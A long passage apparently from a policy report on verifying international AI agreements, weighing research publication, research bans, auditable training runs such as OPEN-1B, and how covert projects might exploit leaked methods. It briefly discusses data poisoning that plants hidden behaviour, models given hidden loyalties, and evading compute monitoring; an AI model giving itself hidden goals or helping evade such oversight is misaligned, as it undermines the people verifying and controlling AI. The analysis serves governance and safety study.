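A commenter on *AI 2040 Plan A*, the project's announcement on the Alignment Forum, thinks the disincentive is overstated because the first company to use a method still benefits from its head start. This is plausible, since competitors would need time to test the method and train a model with it. The project also expects some research to continue, partly because many researchers enjoy it and better models enlarge the whole market. But a head start in selling a model does not create an algorithmic overhang if the verifier has known the method from the beginning. Publishing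 methods could therefore remove most of the reward for keeping them secret and still leave companies some reward for research.

### Whether a cheating developer would publish

If publication were voluntary, a developer planning to cheat would publish its ordinary methods and keep its best one secret. Other companies' publications would still raise the verifier's baseline, but they might not reduce h. Suppose the best public method has A = 2 and the cheat's has A = 6, so h = 3. Honest developers then publish an improvement that raises the best public A to 4. If the cheat's technique does the same job as the improvement, the cheat's A stays at 6 and h falls to 1.5. If the two can be combined, the cheat's A rises to 12 and h stays at 3. The actual effect is probably in between, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the gains from different innovations overlap.

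Total Research Transparency does not depend on the developer's honesty in this way. Monitoring devices record the work, so a company reveals a method the first time it uses it in a research data centre. The company could not secretly use a better method to save compute on a declared run, because outsiders could read the code and see how much compute the run needed. It also could not surprise regulators with how capable a model is.

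The company could try to disguise the method, for instance by writing confusing code or hiding the important part among the secret training settings. But outsiders who buy compute at the site could still measure how quickly the model improves, so they could discover that the method was three times as efficient as expected without understanding why.

Anyone determined to cheat would therefore have to do the research on paper or on undeclared chips. This is harder for methods that, like the Transformer, help most at scale, because tests on a small hidden cluster would not reveal their full value. But the logs would not record a run at an undeclared site, and the people working there could also build on every published method.

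### Data that stays hidden

The AI Futures Project guesses, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under Total Research Transparency, compared with 47% under Filtered Transparency, the design that relies on auditors' reports. Much of the progress that didn't leak would be in data. The project acknowledged to a commenter that most training data would be in the opaque database, where only AI systems could examine it fully.

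If a third of each year's progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, stayed hidden and nobody rediscovered it, the gap would grow large enough to matter over several years. With methods improving 2.8-fold a year, a verifier that relied on public information would fall behind by a factor of 1.4 each year, or 2.8 after three years. The hidden share could be larger, since Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more to pre-training than better model designs.

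Plan A might even widen this part of the gap by design. The AI Futures Project wants regulation to steer companies towards kinds of progress that do not spread easily, such as huge collections of practice tasks for reinforcement learning or software designed around particular chips. This would keep progress away from covert projects, but also out of the public record that verifiers read.

However, a verifier does not need to possess the data. It can rebuild some of the data from the published code that filtered it. For the rest, it could use the same kind of small comparison runs that could measure a secret method in a sealed facility, if the operators allowed experiments that used the data without displaying it. The publication gap would remain, but h for the verifier would be close to 1. The Plan A proposal does not specify such a test, and an agreement meant to control algorithmic overhang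 would need one.

### Better regulation and less concentrated power

The AI Futures Project designed Total Research Transparency mainly to improve regulation, rather than to reduce algorithmic overhang. Under Plan A, officials would have to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, which algorithms to ban and whether a company's safety case is sound. If the evidence is secret, the best-informed experts work for the companies the officials are regulating. Publishing it lets academics, competitors and courts look for mistakes. One member of the project estimates that about 90% of the information relevant to safety decisions would reach the wider world, compared with 40% under Filtered Transparency. The project chose Total Research Transparency mainly because it considers poor regulation a greater danger than covert projects.

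The second reason is to limit the power of companies and governments. A company that trains its models in secret could give them hidden loyalties, and a government could order it to. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the plan, argues that people deserve to know exactly what values developers put into AI systems. He compares this to the ingredient label on food. Public methods would also help companies in other countries catch up, so that no single company or state controlled the best AI.

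The commenters on the reply to Krier were less sure that published code would reveal hidden loyalties. One would rather have the weights, because more of the existing tools for examining a model work on weights alone. Another pointed out that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, makes up a growing share of training. Code and data show less about what a model has learned this way.

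The project lists several disadvantages. One is "safety theatre". Companies might avoid research that could embarrass them, such as tests of whether their models misbehave, because they could not keep the results private. They would also have less reason to pay for safety research that competitors could use for free. The project suggests large public subsidies, or temporary patents that let the inventors of a safety technique deploy more capable models for a while. In another variant, companies would publish their methods in comprehensive patents and keep exclusive rights to them for some years. For a verifier, this would be as good as free publication, because anyone could still read about the methods.

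### Opposition from companies and governments

The project also expects opposition from the leading AI companies and much of the US executive branch. The companies would lose trade secrets, and the United States would lose some of its lead over China. The Planned Obsolescence essay supports the idea but calls it "a very tall order", and says governments will probably have to settle for third-party audits.

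In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects more basically that the deal would attract China by offering access to American algorithms and time to catch up, and that these same terms would make it unacceptable in Washington. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the US lead as containment. Monitoring can show whether a state is keeping its promises, but it cannot give the state a reason to keep them as technology and relative power change.

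Publication is an especially risky concession if the deal might not last. According to Friedman, the project's own analysis puts the chance that the agreement collapses or becomes seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%. After a collapse, governments could bring chips back under national control but could not take back published methods. A commenter on the project's announcement argued that policymakers should therefore prefer plans they can amend later. Another worried that new techniques could make existing open-weight models dangerously capable.

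Publication also leaves open what to do about a method once everyone has seen it. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* discusses a scene from Plan A in which a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while in use. Chinese regulators think the technique is safe, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until Xi Jinping agrees to a mutual ban. The essay objects that a treaty should provide a procedure for settling such disputes, and that states would hesitate to sign one that only informed them about what to fight over. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had deliberately left this open, would welcome a better procedure, and still considered the arrangement an improvement on the present situation. For algorithmic overhang, the objection means that knowing h = 1 is of little use unless someone has the authority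 to lower a compute limit when a newly published method makes it too generous.

Some supporters value Plan A's general direction more than its full design. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, does not agree with everything in the plan but likes its push for transparency and wider access to AI. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, thinks verification and very strong transparency would achieve a lot even if governments carried out the rest of the plan badly. The AI Futures Project says Plan A could work with weaker transparency. According to Rodriguez and Cox, Plan A's authors put the chance that governments adopt it or something like it at 5–20%.

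### Smaller steps towards publication

Fist and colleagues at the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, recommend a much more modest change. They want companies to voluntarily publish what they know about the sources of AI progress, how well AI can automate particular research tasks, and how far each company has automated its own research. They would limit legal mandates to risk management, such as safety frameworks and incident reports.

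They expect little commercial harm, because most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already know the industry-wide technical facts. This shared knowledge also makes the proposal useful against algorithmic overhang. If every leading laboratory knows a technique but none has published it, each has an efficiency advantage over a regulator that reads only public work. Publishing the technique would remove that advantage without any laboratory losing its lead. But Fist and colleagues would exempt some cutting-edge breakthroughs, particularly those that foreign companies lack, which are the most likely source of a large h.

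Returning fully to the level of disclosure in the GPT-3 period would go further, because a verifier could repeat the training at small scale and measure its efficiency. The information would still arrive late if companies published only when they released a model. At the historical rate of progress, a company that had used a method internally for six months would have h = 1.7 until it published.

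The AI Futures Project's list of near-term policies includes narrowing the gap between the models companies use internally and those the public can use. The critical essay on the deal also supports this, as a way to help people understand AI and share its benefits. Earlier release would let a verifier test a company's best model sooner, though test scores are still a limited way to judge a training method. Reports on internal models would also give earlier warning. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in Congress in June 2026, would require incident reports for unreleased models, including ones that can substantially speed up AI research.

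### OPEN-1B, a fully auditable training run

Even a developer that publishes its code and data may not have trained the model as it says. Computers round after each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result, and different chips use different orders. Someone who follows a published recipe exactly will therefore get slightly different weights, and cannot tell whether the difference comes from rounding or from something the developer left out.

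Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, describe a language model that avoids this problem. Their company, Gensyn, fixed the order of every sum, the order of the data and the source of every random number. An auditor can repeat any training step on an ordinary computer and get exactly the same result as the original cluster. Gensyn released:

- the final weights and a saved copy of the model from every 100 steps
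- the whole pre-training dataset, about 450 billion tokens from public sources
- the code for training and evaluation
- a tool for repeating and checking individual steps.

The run had 80,957 steps. Repeating all of them on one H100 chip at the original speed would take more than three and a half years, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check different steps. Checking a random sample of steps would catch a developer that had falsified 1% of the run. But a few altered documents can be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in a model, so the volunteers would have to check every step to rule that out.

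OPEN-1B is very small by frontier standards. It has 1.61 billion parameters, and Gensyn trained it on 400 billion tokens with 48 H100s over 29.5 days. Training it took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. That is a thousandth of the estimate for DeepSeek-R1 and less than half the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would require approval.

Donaghy and colleagues also put the cost of exactly repeatable training at about five times that of well-optimised ordinary training. Their measurements imply nearly seven times when the system also recorded a hash of the model's state at every step, as it did in the released run. If the fivefold cost held at larger scales, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $35 million instead of $7 million at the rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed. Faster hashing should reduce the difference.

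Gensyn's model averaged 25.4 on tests, compared with 31.9 for the similar OLMo 2 1B. Most of the gap may be due to data, since OLMo 2 1B trained on ten times as many tokens. But Gensyn also used low-precision arithmetic to limit the slowdown, and its model ended with a somewhat higher loss than the same design trained conventionally.

An audit of this kind shows that the developer used the method it declared, but not that it has no better method elsewhere. Gensyn adapted its recipe from OLMo 2, so it had few training secrets to lose, though it describes the software library that makes the calculations repeatable as proprietary. A frontier company would have much more to hide. Total Research Transparency would also withhold the weights and much of the data that OPEN-1B's auditors need, so anyone repeating a frontier training step would have to do it inside the research data centre.

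## Restricting research so that no new gap opens

Governments could also try to stop developers from finding better methods. If nobody has a method that the verifier lacks, h stays at 1. Unlike disclosure or publication, restricting research would also keep public progress from shrinking the clusters that a verifier has to watch.

### The research MIRI's draft would restrict

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", but see no other way to stop better methods from raising capability under a fixed compute limit. They also worry that an approach other than deep learning, the basis of current AI, might need so little compute that chip controls would miss it. They suspect that much more efficient methods exist because people learn from far less data than current models do.

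The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would significantly increase the capability of general-purpose AI or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- methods for training outside monitored facilities or evading the compute thresholds
- better ways to manufacture AI chips
- faster or more efficient chip designs.

Better training methods are the direct source of algorithmic overhang. Restrictions on other research mainly help the verifier keep track of compute. More efficient chips, for example, draw less power for the same performance, so a hidden data centre that used them would be harder to find.

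An international technical body would classify each restricted activity as controlled or prohibited, and could reclassify it as the field changed. Controlled research could continue, but governments would have to monitor it and make it available for review, so that A(known to the verifier) could rise along with A(private). Prohibited research would have to stop, and nobody could fund, teach, host or publish it, which would keep A(private) from rising.

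Someone might still discover a prohibited method by accident. Each government would set up a secure system for reporting and containing such discoveries and share the reports with the technical body. The verifier would then know of the method even though nobody could use it.

Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate modelling, would remain legal if it did not advance general capabilities. That boundary will be hard to draw, since a better way to filter medical data might also improve the data for a general-purpose model. Scher and colleagues leave such questions to the technical body.

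### Progress through compute or through methods

The AI Futures Project's Plan A is milder. Research would continue in public. Governments would ban only particular techniques and try to make most progress come from larger training runs.

The source of progress matters because a covert project can benefit from better methods but not from other people's chips. Suppose governments allow effective compute to grow a hundredfold. A covert project with a fixed stock of hidden chips gains nothing if all the growth comes from additional monitored chips, but its effective compute also grows a hundredfold if all the growth comes from methods it can copy.

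The disadvantage is that the stock of chips keeps growing, which makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous the later it comes. Forethought calculates that a collapse in 2033 would make the intelligence explosion 25 times faster. By 2040 the figure would be about 600, so an explosion that would have lasted a year could be over in a day. According to thezvi, the AI Futures Project's answer includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which a government that breaks the deal risks losing its chips. This could deter a deliberate breach, but only if each side believes the other would carry out the threat in a crisis.

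Governments could instead restrict the supply of compute and let methods improve. *Plan A* acknowledges, in its suggestions for further work, that this version would be easier to enforce. A contributor from Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong, estimates in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* that heavy restrictions on compute could often gain 15 to 30 years on their own.

| Approach | Compute | Methods | Main weakness |
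|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | Limited | Frozen as far as possible | Small-scale research is hard to detect |
| Plan A | Grows | Slowed and made public | A collapse would release a huge stock of chips |
| Compute-limited variant | Limited | Keep improving | Ever smaller clusters become dangerous |

The choice also matters for national rules. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) defines pacing as controlling when AI systems above a specified capability level appear in a country. A government could do this by slowing either the growth of compute or the improvement of methods.

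### Whether limits on compute slow research

The compute-limited variant relies on scarce compute slowing the search for better methods. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It borrows a standard model from the economics of ideas:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

Here dA/dt is the rate at which algorithmic efficiency rises, X is the compute spent on experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that the percentage growth rate of A is proportional to X^λ / A^β. As methods improve, researchers therefore need more and more experimental compute to keep that rate constant.

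In the long run, A grows λ/β times as fast as X on a logarithmic scale. Suppose experimental compute quadruples every year while efficiency grows 2.8-fold. If experimental compute then only doubles each year, efficiency growth will eventually fall to about 1.7-fold a year. If experimental compute stops growing, methods will still improve, but ever more slowly.

MIRI's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* is less encouraging. In it, Barnett catalogued 36 pre-training innovations behind two leading open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The list covers only innovations the developers used, including those carried over from earlier versions of the models.

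For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute needed to train every model in the paper that introduced it. He also recorded the combined speed of the chips. The original Transformer paper, for example, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on one machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training compute. They were faster ways to do mathematically identical calculations, so nobody had to train a full model to check them. Some still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, a technique for spreading training across chips, used hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

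Barnett then calculated that capping each project at the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. Limiting researchers to eight H100s would have had a similar effect. Barnett also infers that US export controls on chips are unlikely to slow rival states' research into methods.

The MIRI draft would let anyone keep 16 H100s unmonitored, twice the number in Barnett's cap. At top speed, these chips could perform 10^21 operations, roughly the GPT-2 cap, in about 17 hours, and could repeat all the training in the Transformer paper in about 40 minutes. The draft's chip limits would therefore leave a great deal of research possible, so it needs a separate ban on that research.

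Compute limits may restrict research more in future. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than the 1.3-fold annual improvement in compute per dollar. If these trends continue, the median innovation of this kind in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP, and the median hardware will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. Barnett thinks caps at those levels could slow progress. This fits the theoretical model, since researchers under a fixed cap could at first pursue ideas that need little compute, but the cap would restrict them more as those ideas ran out.

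The study undercounts the compute behind each innovation because it leaves out failed experiments, earlier work that the innovation built on, and later tests at larger scale. On the other hand, researchers facing a cap would waste less compute and look for ideas that need less of it. The sample includes no innovations that closed developers kept to themselves, and none from post-training, the refinement that follows pre-training. Barnett suggests that post-training innovations may need less compute to develop. The sample may also be skewed because developers tend to cite their own work. DeepSeek developed five of the 17 innovations catalogued for DeepSeek-V3.

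Half of the innovations also do not necessarily account for half of the progress, because the count gives the Transformer the same weight as a minor improvement, even though the Transformer's benefit grows with scale. The Transformer also took less compute to develop than many other innovations, so a cap that allowed only small experiments could still have let through the most valuable discovery of the period. The cap might have prevented the larger training runs that showed how valuable the discovery was.

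### How a verifier could detect forbidden research

Scher likewise concludes that small experiments are practically undetectable, because he knows of no way to find every cluster of about eight H100s in the world. But engineers report that many ideas that work in small tests fail in larger ones. A covert team that wants to know whether its method will improve a frontier model therefore needs more chips, which makes it easier to find.

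Scher's 28 candidate mechanisms fall into four groups:

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Covert projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants |
| Declared high-risk organisations | 12 | Resident auditors, AI code review, registration of research plans |
| Declared chips | 5 | Review of training runs, monitoring of what AI models are asked to do |
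| Spread of dangerous knowledge and models | 3 | Security for algorithms, limits on AI systems that can do AI research |

Whistleblowers are among the most promising ways to detect secret research, because they can reveal a project that leaves little physical trace. Scher cites as a model the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Exposing a secret state project is more dangerous than reporting bank fraud, so the MIRI draft would also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. It would cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented them from reporting a violation.

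Resident auditors would work full-time inside organisations whose legal research resembles the banned kind. Under the MIRI draft, these auditors would come from the United States and China. Scher and colleagues point out that US meat producers may not slaughter animals unless government inspectors are on site. An AI auditor's job is harder than a meat inspector's, since a researcher can think about a forbidden algorithm while working on a permitted one. Auditors are therefore better at stopping an organisation from testing and using a new method than at stopping someone from thinking of it.

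Tracking researchers may be feasible because few people can advance the frontier of AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. The head of an Amazon AI laboratory said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model. Inspectors could interview these researchers and check where they work. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with former Soviet nuclear scientists. But about 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. A breakthrough from an unknown researcher would be much harder to prevent.

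The draft also allows inspections of suspected secret sites, with access within 24 hours. Each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose initial members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives states no right to refuse such inspections, though no state has ever demanded one under it.

Restricting research becomes harder as AI systems do more of it. A covert project would then need fewer people who might reveal it, and could copy the AI systems doing its research at will. Scher suggests that an agreement could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require low scores on tests of AI research ability. Models that met these limits would be much less useful to ordinary programmers, and the limits would not stop a covert project that already had the weights of a more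 capable model.

Scher is unsure how easy verification would be. He considers secret data centres the hardest problem and favours using whistleblowers and intelligence work to find them. For declared organisations, he prefers automated review of code and AI use.

### Secret discoveries under a ban

A research ban could make a secret discovery more valuable. Public methods would stop improving, so a violator could keep its advantage for decades instead of soon losing it to competitors. The worst outcome would be for one well-funded government to violate the ban while honest researchers obeyed it.

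The main reply is that far fewer people would be looking for better methods. Scher guesses that a credible criminal ban would cut frontier research to 1–10% of its previous level, though he calls the figure speculative. Suppose 10% of the effort continued, all of it inside one covert project, and progress fell in proportion. Scaled down from the historical rate, the project's methods would improve by about 11% a year, and h would reach 2.8 after ten years. With 1% of the effort, h would be only about 1.1 after ten years. But progress could fall less than proportionally, because the remaining researchers could start with the best ideas. A single lucky discovery could also produce a large h at once.

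The violator could freely use any method it discovered only on its hidden chips. This limit offers less protection as the method improves. One commenter in the *AI 2040 Plan A* discussion fears that researchers will discover an algorithm efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. The commenter wants to restrict advanced AI knowledge to people with security clearances and to place US and Chinese officials in each other's laboratories.

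Another participant objected that both governments would then know of any such algorithm and could secretly run it. h would be 1 for each government's inspectors, but neither government could tell whether the other was using the algorithm. The first commenter accepted that this would still be very dangerous and defended the restrictions mainly as a way to delay the algorithm's discovery.

### Safety research and scientific freedom

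Research restrictions could also block work that makes AI safer. Some safety methods need testing on models more capable than today's, and a technique that makes a model easier to control may also make it more capable. Scher and colleagues consider a related proposal to pause briefly and then have advanced AI systems do the safety research. They object that early systems may not be able to solve the problem, and more capable ones could be dangerous before anyone has solved it.

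Their draft would let researchers keep using current models and train modest new ones with approved methods. Whether this is enough depends on which kind of safety research matters most. The commenter who favours security clearances values theoretical work of the kind MIRI has done, which needs hardly any compute. Researchers who learn mainly by experimenting on frontier models would lose much more.

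Governments have restricted research before. Since 1946, US law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even privately. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979. The United States also used arms-export rules to restrict private work on cryptography until 1996. Cryptography is probably the closer comparison to AI research, since private researchers can develop it on ordinary computers. Scientists have sometimes accepted limits voluntarily, as biologists did in 1975 for the most dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

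Secrecy can also make the rules worse. In response to the proposal for security clearances, a member of the AI Futures Project said that restricting what researchers may say would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and safety cases, but they were open to stricter controls given enough political support and a way to limit the harm. Scher warns that governments could misuse some of his mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

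Scher and colleagues answer that a race to superintelligence would threaten freedom more, because it could give a handful of people unrivalled power. They would limit abuse through narrow legal powers, international control and transparency. Their answer depends on superintelligence being possible soon and too dangerous to build. A research ban is out of proportion if a government only wants to keep its compute thresholds accurate, since inspectors who know the private methods can bring h down to 1 without stopping anyone's research.

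## What shared methods give covert projects and rival states

Inspection and publication narrow the verification gap by letting more people know about a method, but some of those people may be the ones the verifier wants to stop.

A published method would help covert projects, rival states and small groups to different degrees. A covert project gets more out of its hidden chips, which it cannot easily add to. A rival state with large data centres can use the method at full scale. A small group gains little until the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls to what it can afford.

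### Why nobody can recall a method

A government that regrets letting chips go can stop selling replacements, trace the chips or seize them. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could find 98.5% of existing AI chips by using physical traces and sales records. *Introducing Plan A* explains that most of the chips are in giant data centres that use as much electricity as whole power plants produce, and that inspectors would find the rest through customer records from companies such as Nvidia. Chips also wear out, which would steadily weaken a covert project that could not buy new ones. One participant in an online discussion of the plan put their working life at about five years.

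A method costs nothing to copy and does not wear out. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways outsiders could obtain a company's methods, including some that exploit people rather than computers. Experts at their workshop thought even an idea as important as the Transformer's central mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

A laboratory cannot undo publication, so it has a reason to wait when nobody knows how dangerous a method is. But the advantage of secrecy is temporary, because competitors discover the same method or a better one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the advantage to last only weeks for some advances and years for others. The harm from publication therefore depends on how much sooner it gives the method to people who would have found or stolen it anyway.

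### How a published gain lowers the compute needed

If a new method is g times as efficient as the old one, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls to

C(new) = C(old) / g

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^25 FLOP with the best public method, and a laboratory then publishes a method 2.8 times as efficient. Anyone can then reach the same capability with about 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP. A covert project with 1,000 H100 chips, running at 40% of top speed, would finish training in about three and a half months instead of nearly ten.

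The table below shows how the original requirement of 10^25 FLOP would fall if laboratories published all their progress and the compute needed halved every eight months. It uses the rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024. The last column gives the training time on 16 H100s at 40% of top speed, since MIRI's draft treaty would let anyone keep that many chips unmonitored.

| Years of published progress | Compute needed (FLOP) | Rental cost | Time on 16 H100s |
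|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | $7 million | 50 years |
| 1 | 3.5 × 10^24 | $2.5 million | 18 years |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^23 | $310,000 | 2.2 years |
| 5 | 5.5 × 10^22 | $39,000 | 3.3 months |

After five years, chip inspections could no longer keep the capability away from a small group. The table probably exaggerates how quickly this would happen, because some of the most valuable methods help much less in small runs. But it leaves out cheaper chips, which would make it happen sooner.

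Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, made a steeper projection, based on a think tank's estimate that the cost of training a given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. At that rate, training a model in 2029 as good as the best of 2024 would cost about as much as a family car. Kembery also described a "slipstream effect", in which frontier models automate AI research and so reduce the compute that everyone else needs. Kembery accepted that efficiency gains might reach a ceiling, and that it was unclear whether better frontier models would make small ones less worth building.

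Small groups may be able to improve an existing model instead of training one from scratch. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point to cheap techniques for improving a finished model, such as fine-tuning, better prompts, and software that helps the model work through a task. A small team could apply these to a downloaded model, and a threshold on training compute would not catch it.

The dangers Kembery lists include help with biological weapons and with cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. By the time a small group can train a model with these abilities, the leading developers will usually have had them for years. That gives defenders time to find and fix weak software, but it helps less against biological weapons, since vaccines and protective equipment take longer to develop and distribute. The same efficiency gains also have ordinary benefits, because smaller models are cheaper to run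 and can work on a person's own device without sending private data to a company.

### How much would leak

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much algorithmic progress would reach outsiders, including covert projects, under each of its three designs for sharing research. The last column below shows how much a covert project would gain if the leaked share applied to progress on a logarithmic scale and methods improved 2.8-fold a year. At that rate, the legal projects' own methods would become about 170 times as efficient over five years.

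| Design | Share that leaks | Covert project's efficiency gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Total Research Transparency (almost all research public) | 67% | 31× |
| Filtered Transparency (inspectors' reports only) | 47% | 11× |
| Algorithmic Security (nobody leaves the site) | 14% | 2× |

The estimates depend mainly on how much progress comes from large datasets, which are harder to copy than a new architecture. The AI Futures Project says its members are not security experts and would like experts to make their own forecasts, including how long each leak would take. The percentages count a method as leaked whether it reaches a covert project in a week or after four years, although it would be much less useful after four years.

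Filtered Transparency would keep only 20 percentage points more of the progress secret than full publication, because researchers would still go home and talk about their work. But a covert project would learn less under full publication if publication reduced the commercial reward for research enough to slow progress to less than about 70% of its rate under Filtered Transparency. The AI Futures Project relies on this effect, since its main protection against leaks is having fewer new methods to leak.

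The AI Futures Project also thinks that a covert project could not do much with what it learned. In one branch of its scenario, China hides the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, and roughly half of them do AI research, so the legal projects have about 200 times as much research compute as the covert one. The covert project therefore takes more than ten years to do work that the leading companies could have finished in about one. The AI Futures Project is confident that inspectors would have found the covert project by 2040, partly because it expects lie detectors to improve a great deal.

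This comparison is the basis for its view that poor regulation is the greater danger. If officials approve an unsafe method at a legal project, the project can immediately run it on vast amounts of compute. A covert project that copies the method can run it only on a small, fixed stock of chips. Publishing the method would help outsiders find flaws in the legal projects but would also help the covert one.

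The argument is weaker if a much more efficient method exists. A commenter on *Additional Research for Plan A* noted that the AI Futures Project's median estimate for a secret project was 1.5 million H100-equivalents, more than in the scenario. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, as the commenter assumed, those chips could run more than a million simulated brains. A member of the AI Futures Project replied that the figure did not allow for detection, and that Plan A would leave a covert project few new methods to copy. But the covert project could still look for a more efficient method itself, and the commenter asked what would stop it from recreating algorithms everyone else had agreed not to use.

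The same member also considers covert projects much more worrying if the deal begins when AI systems are already rapidly improving AI. A hidden project would then need fewer new ideas to reach a dangerous capability, so its shortage of chips would delay it for less time.

### The case for guarding methods

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain why a company or government might prefer secrecy. A rival that cannot buy enough chips can still copy better training methods and gain part of the growth in effective compute. The paper cites estimates that better methods triple effective compute each year while the compute used in frontier training grows about fivefold, for a combined 15-fold increase a year.

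One example is DeepSeek, whose models matched leading American ones on several tests with roughly a tenth of the training compute and budget. The company reported spending $5.6 million on the final training run of DeepSeek-V3. That figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. DeepSeek therefore shows that good methods can make up for some missing compute, but not that a developer can do without it.

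A stolen method can also be more valuable than a stolen model. The thief can use a model's weights immediately, but they soon become outdated, whereas a method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues imagine that a rival had obtained reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique for training models on people's judgements of their answers, before its inventors described it publicly. The rival could have made all its later language models much more useful.

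A thief can use a stolen training method only with enough chips, data and skilled engineers, but one without them could still sell the method to a state that has them. Rival states can therefore gain the most from a frontier training method. For small groups, techniques that improve finished models with few resources matter more.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose five levels of security to protect methods. The first two are largely precautions that many companies may already take. The third adds formal classification of secrets, as well as programmes to detect disloyal staff. The fourth and fifth include measures such as isolated and shielded buildings, background checks to government standards, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. Companies might need government help to reach those levels, and research would slow down.

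At every level above the first, companies would also divide up information so that fewer people knew a whole method. This makes theft harder, but it can also make verification harder. Fewer employees would be able to recognise and report a violation, and a verifier without its own access would face a larger h. A government that wanted both secrecy and verification would have to give inspectors access across these internal barriers.

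Brass-Gershovich and colleagues do not say which methods companies should keep secret. They consider it an open question whether spreading general improvements does more good than harm, and think the answer may change as new capabilities appear. Their evidence shows what the original developer can lose from a leak, but it does not contradict the AI Futures Project's claim that secrecy leads to worse regulation.

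### Banned techniques and a growing stock of chips

In July 2026 Forethought published a critique of Plan A that considers what would happen if the deal collapsed. A government that left the deal could almost immediately adopt techniques that had been published but banned, and compute would have kept growing while the deal was in force.

Forethought's arithmetic starts from the AI Futures Project's own forecasts. From 2030 to the start of 2033, the stock of compute grows by a factor of 10^0.7, or about five, each year. Over three years this gives 10^2.1, or roughly 100. One more year at that pace and six slower years add another factor of about 100 by 2040. If each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion s times as fast, then K times the compute makes it faster by

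speed-up = s^(log10 K)

With s = 5 and K = 100, this gives Forethought's figure of 5^2 = 25 for a collapse in 2033. In an August interview with Lawfare, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project guessed that s was about 3, so he estimated that 100 times the compute would give a speed-up of about 10 times. The table applies both values to an explosion that would otherwise last a year.

| Collapse of the deal | Compute compared with 2030 | Duration if s = 5 | Duration if s = 3 |
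|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100× | 15 days | 41 days |
| 2040 | 10,000× | 14 hours | 4.5 days |

Even the slower figures would leave governments little time to respond. But both sets of figures assume that extra compute speeds up every part of the work. A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's essay objected that some steps take a fixed time. If researchers have to wait a week for the result of a trial, more chips will not shorten that wait. Suppose such waiting took up a tenth of the original year. With everything else 25 times as fast, the explosion would take about 50 days instead of 15, and no amount of compute could bring it below 37 days.

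The banned techniques would add to the effect of the chips. If the techniques together were ten times as efficient as the permitted ones, a state that broke the deal in 2033 would have about 1,000 times the effective compute of a 2030 project using the permitted methods. "Almost at once" is probably too strong for techniques that require training a new frontier model, especially if the ban had prevented anyone from testing them at scale, but it is more plausible for techniques that improve an existing model.

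Forethought fears that this would make the pause unstable. More companies and countries would have enough chips and knowledge for a very fast intelligence explosion, and each would be tempted to start first in case another did. How much this counts against Plan A depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. If an ordinary intelligence explosion is already almost certain to kill everyone, making it faster does little additional harm, but if a shortage of compute would otherwise have prevented the explosion, Plan A could create a new danger.

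### Whether governments would destroy the new chips

Plan A would make the new data centres easy to destroy. American centres would be in Mongolia, within China's reach, and Chinese ones would be in Canada. Each country's chips would also need regular coded messages from the other country to keep running. Kokotajlo describes this as a fail-safe that would return both countries to roughly the compute they had before the deal.

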